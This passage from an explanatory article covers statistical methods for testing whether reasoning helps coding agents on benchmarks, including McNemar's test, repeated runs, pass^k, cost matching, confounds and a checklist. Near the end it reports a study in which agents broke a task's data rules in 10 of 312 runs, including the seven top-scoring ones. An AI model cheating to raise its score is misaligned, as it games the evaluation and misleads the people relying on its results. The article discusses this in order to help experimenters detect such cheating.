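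If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the gain to be detected, the number of full benchmark runs needed for each version is about

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. For the median standard deviation, it reproduces Bjarnason and colleagues' figures of 9 runs for a two-point gain and 36 for a one-point gain. A gain of 2.2 points requires 2, 8 or 11 runs when $\sigma$ is 0.7, 1.5 or 1.8, respectively.

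Running each of two versions eight times on 500 tasks takes 8,000 attempts. Leaving out tasks that both versions always solve or always fail in pilot runs would save money, and these tasks provide little information about the difference between the versions. However, the measured gain would then apply only to the selected tasks and would look larger than the gain on the full benchmark.

### McNemar's test

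When two versions attempt the same tasks, many tasks end the same way for both. McNemar's test sets those aside. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the version with thoughts solves, and $c$ the number that only the version without them solves. If thoughts made no difference, each of these $b+c$ tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a fair coin. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

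$$p = 2\sum_{i=\max(b,c)}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

(If $b=c$, the p-value is 1.)

Suppose an agent resolves 336 of 500 tasks without thoughts and 347 with them, a gain of 11 tasks, or 2.2 percentage points. These totals come from MiniMax's scores for dropping and keeping earlier thoughts, but MiniMax did not publish results for each task, so the splits below are invented.

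| Both solve | Only with thoughts | Only without thoughts | Neither solves | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 307 | 40 | 29 | 124 | 0.23 |
| 329 | 18 | 7 | 146 | 0.043 |
| 336 | 11 | 0 | 153 | 0.001 |

The gain is the same in every row. With a split of 40 to 29, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that thoughts help. With a split of 11 to 0, it would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. An analysis that treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples would give $p \approx 0.45$ in every row, because it would ignore that both versions attempted the same tasks.

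A few lines of Python do the calculation:

```python
from math import comb

def mcnemar(b, c):
    n, k = b + c, max(b, c)
    return min(1, 2 * sum(comb(n, i) for i in range(k, n + 1)) / 2**n)

mcnemar(40, 29)   # 0.228
mcnemar(11, 0)    # 0.00098
```

The 11-to-0 split is unlikely. If an agent solves a task with probability $q$, two independent runs disagree on it with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is twice the task's contribution to the variance of the number of tasks solved. A standard deviation of 1.5 points is 7.5 tasks, so two runs of an unchanged agent should disagree on about $2 \times 7.5^2 \approx 112$ tasks. Even with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, they should disagree on about 25. A real gain of 11 tasks will therefore usually be mixed in with dozens of tasks whose results changed by chance.

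On a small benchmark, even a large gain may depend on very few tasks. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 tasks, of which a new method fixes eight and breaks one, a gain of 35 percentage points but with $p \approx 0.04$. *NeutronGym* (2026), a study of agents that design scientific instruments, reports the number of disagreements with each p-value so that readers can see how many cases the result depends on. It uses the exact test because the common chi-square approximation is unreliable when there are few disagreements.

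Liu and Han's results show why the number of comparisons matters too. They turned thinking off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks in three harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent, the score fell by 11.1 points, with ten tasks getting worse and two getting better. Counting only the direction of those changes gives $p \approx 0.04$, but a simple correction for testing three harnesses multiplies the p-value by three, to about 0.12. The score changed little in Claude Code and OpenCode, perhaps because the agent made up for the missing thinking by taking more steps. The median number of steps rose from 103.5 to 126 in Claude Code and from 56 to 78.5 in OpenCode.

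When each version runs eight times on each of 500 tasks, the two can be compared with a paired bootstrap. This means averaging each version's results on each task, taking the difference, and repeatedly resampling the 500 differences to see how much their mean varies. Treating the runs as 4,000 independent pairs would be misleading, because one unusual task could count as eight wins. The paired bootstrap also shows how well the result might carry over to similar tasks.

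### An average can hide a loss of consistency

Repeated runs also make it possible to calculate pass^k, the measure of success on all of $k$ attempts that Xu and colleagues used to compare tool designs. Its optimistic counterpart, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a task that an agent solves in $c$ of $n$ runs, it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

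In the next invented example, two versions of an agent attempt 100 tasks ten times each.

| | Without thoughts | With thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all ten runs | 50 | 30 |
| Tasks solved in only some runs | 20, in five runs each | 40, in eight runs each |
| Tasks never solved | 30 | 30 |
| Average resolve rate | 60% | 62% |
| pass^5 | 50.1% | 38.9% |
| pass@5 | 69.9% | 70.0% |

For the version with thoughts, pass^5, the chance of five successes in a row, is $30\% + 40\% \times 56/252 = 38.9\%$. The average is two points higher than without thoughts, but pass^5 is 11 points lower. A developer who reviews every patch and can ask for another attempt might still prefer the version with thoughts.

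Real agents can be just as inconsistent. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on average, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times.

### Matching compute

Writing out thoughts uses tokens that an agent could otherwise use for more attempts. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) made this argument about prompting methods and found that, on the same budget, sampling several chains of thought and taking the majority answer often did about as well as more elaborate strategies.

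*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the comparison but matched token use more exactly. For each mathematics question, Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to measure how accuracy rose with the number of tokens. Mirzaei then compared each competing method with repeated sampling at the number of tokens that method used. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling, and in ten the method was reliably worse. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and most of the methods had them review their own answers without outside feedback. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that reason about test results, though the matching procedure is still useful.

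A coding agent can't take a majority vote as easily, because two correct patches may look quite different. It needs some way of choosing between attempts, such as running the project's existing tests on each patch. Suppose that in the example above, a run with thoughts costs twice as much as a run without them. For the same money, the agent without thoughts can attempt each task twice. At least one attempt would succeed on

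$$50\% + 20\% \times \left(1-\frac{10}{45}\right) = 65.6\%$$

of the tasks, which is more than the 62% for one attempt with thoughts. But a user gets 65.6% only by always choosing the right patch. Choosing at random gives 60% again, so the selection method has to capture more than a third of the possible gain before two attempts are better. It must not use the hidden tests, and its own cost counts too.

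The other approach is to limit the version that thinks. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) first ran models without thinking, then capped the thinking version at slightly less than the average token use of those runs and made it answer when it reached the cap. This works for single questions. In a long agent run, though, a cap could cut off a thought just before an important edit, and the experiment would then partly measure the harm from the interruption.

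Output tokens alone are a poor measure of cost for an agent that rereads its history at every step. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 in an agent called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the provider served much less of Claude Code's input from cache. A fair comparison should apply the same prices to both versions of the agent and report cached input separately.

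More thinking can also lead to more actions. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that raising the reasoning effort increased the number of turns on SWE-bench Verified but hardly changed it on τ²-bench. An agent at high effort might do better because it ran more tests. If the version without thoughts often reaches its step limit, it's worth repeating the comparison with a higher limit.

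### What can mislead

Tasks that a model saw in training can make thinking look less or more useful than it is. Memorized fixes can hide a benefit by raising scores both with and without thinking, but thinking may also help a model recall a fix, as GPT-5.2 did on a Django task. OpenAI found that models that have seen a task are more likely to succeed because they know details that the hidden tests require but the issue leaves out. Tasks written after the model's training data ends, or taken from a private repository, avoid most of this problem, though someone still has to check that their tests accept any correct fix.

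Prompt tuning can favor one version of the agent over the other. In Anthropic's test of the think tool, the best airline score came from combining the tool with an optimized prompt, but the prompt was not tested alone. *SHERLOC* gave a thinking model and its instruction-following counterpart identical prompts and tools, but the comparison was still unfair because the counterpart could rarely complete the required protocol. The guide *Prompting best practices* has separate advice for each recent Claude model, and its advice for Opus 5.5 covers prompts originally written for use with thinking disabled. Experimenters should revise each version's prompt the same number of times, using tasks outside the final test.

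In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and most final responses to 100 words or fewer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but in a broader set of evaluations run later, the instruction lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This suggests that visible text between actions may help even a model with native thinking, although the limit on final responses could also have contributed to the drop.

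The same post describes a harness that silently dropped reasoning. Claude Code was meant to clear old thinking once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. Users noticed Claude becoming forgetful and repetitive, but Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first. A benchmark run that never pauses for an hour would not trigger this bug. To catch similar faults, an experimenter can save the complete request from a late step and check that it includes the earlier thoughts.

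Default settings can also put an agent in the wrong group. According to Anthropic, thinking is off by default on Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 but on for Claude 5 and later models. The same request can therefore run with or without thinking, depending on the model. The newer models also hide the thinking text by default.

Even when native thinking is off, a model may reason in its visible output. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested three small Qwen3 models on mathematics and science questions with thinking off. Another model classified 92% to 100% of the responses as still containing reasoning. Training can increase this visible reasoning. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), much of the improvement when a model is trained with thinking off comes from reasoning that carries over from its thinking mode. For a coding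 agent, the experimenter should measure how much text comes before each tool call in every version, and describe the condition as "native thinking off" unless the agent writes only actions.

Comparisons between whole products are the least informative. Fan and colleagues note that complete harnesses differ in several ways at once, so a gap between two of them does not show what caused it. One of those differences could easily have a larger effect than reasoning. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe an experiment by Lewis in which changing only how a harness managed a tight context raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

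One study had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each agent with each of two models 52 times. Scores typically varied more between runs of the same agent and model than the average scores varied across the six combinations. When two combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. Experimenters should therefore check every version for cheating before comparing results.

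### A checklist for published claims

| Question about the claim | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did both versions use the same model, harness, tools and tasks? | The gain may have nothing to do with reasoning. |
| Did one version think only before its first action? | The result may show that thinking helps, but not that thinking between actions does. |
| Did the researchers confirm from logs or token counts that the reasoning differed? | The two versions may have been almost the same agent, or the harness may have dropped the thoughts. |
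| Did they measure the visible text before each action? | The version "without reasoning" may have reasoned there. |
| Did they tune the prompts for both versions equally? | The gain may come from the better prompt. |
| Did they run each task several times? | A gain of two or three points may be luck. |
| Do they report how many tasks each version alone solved? | Readers can't run McNemar's test. |
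| Did they correct for testing several models, benchmarks or settings? | One significant result among many may be chance. |
| Do they report steps and total cost, and compare versions at equal cost? | More attempts without thoughts might have worked as well. |
| Do they report pass^k or a similar measure? | The agent may have become less consistent. |
| Are the tasks newer than the model's training data, with checked tests? | Memory or faulty grading may have changed the size of the gain. |
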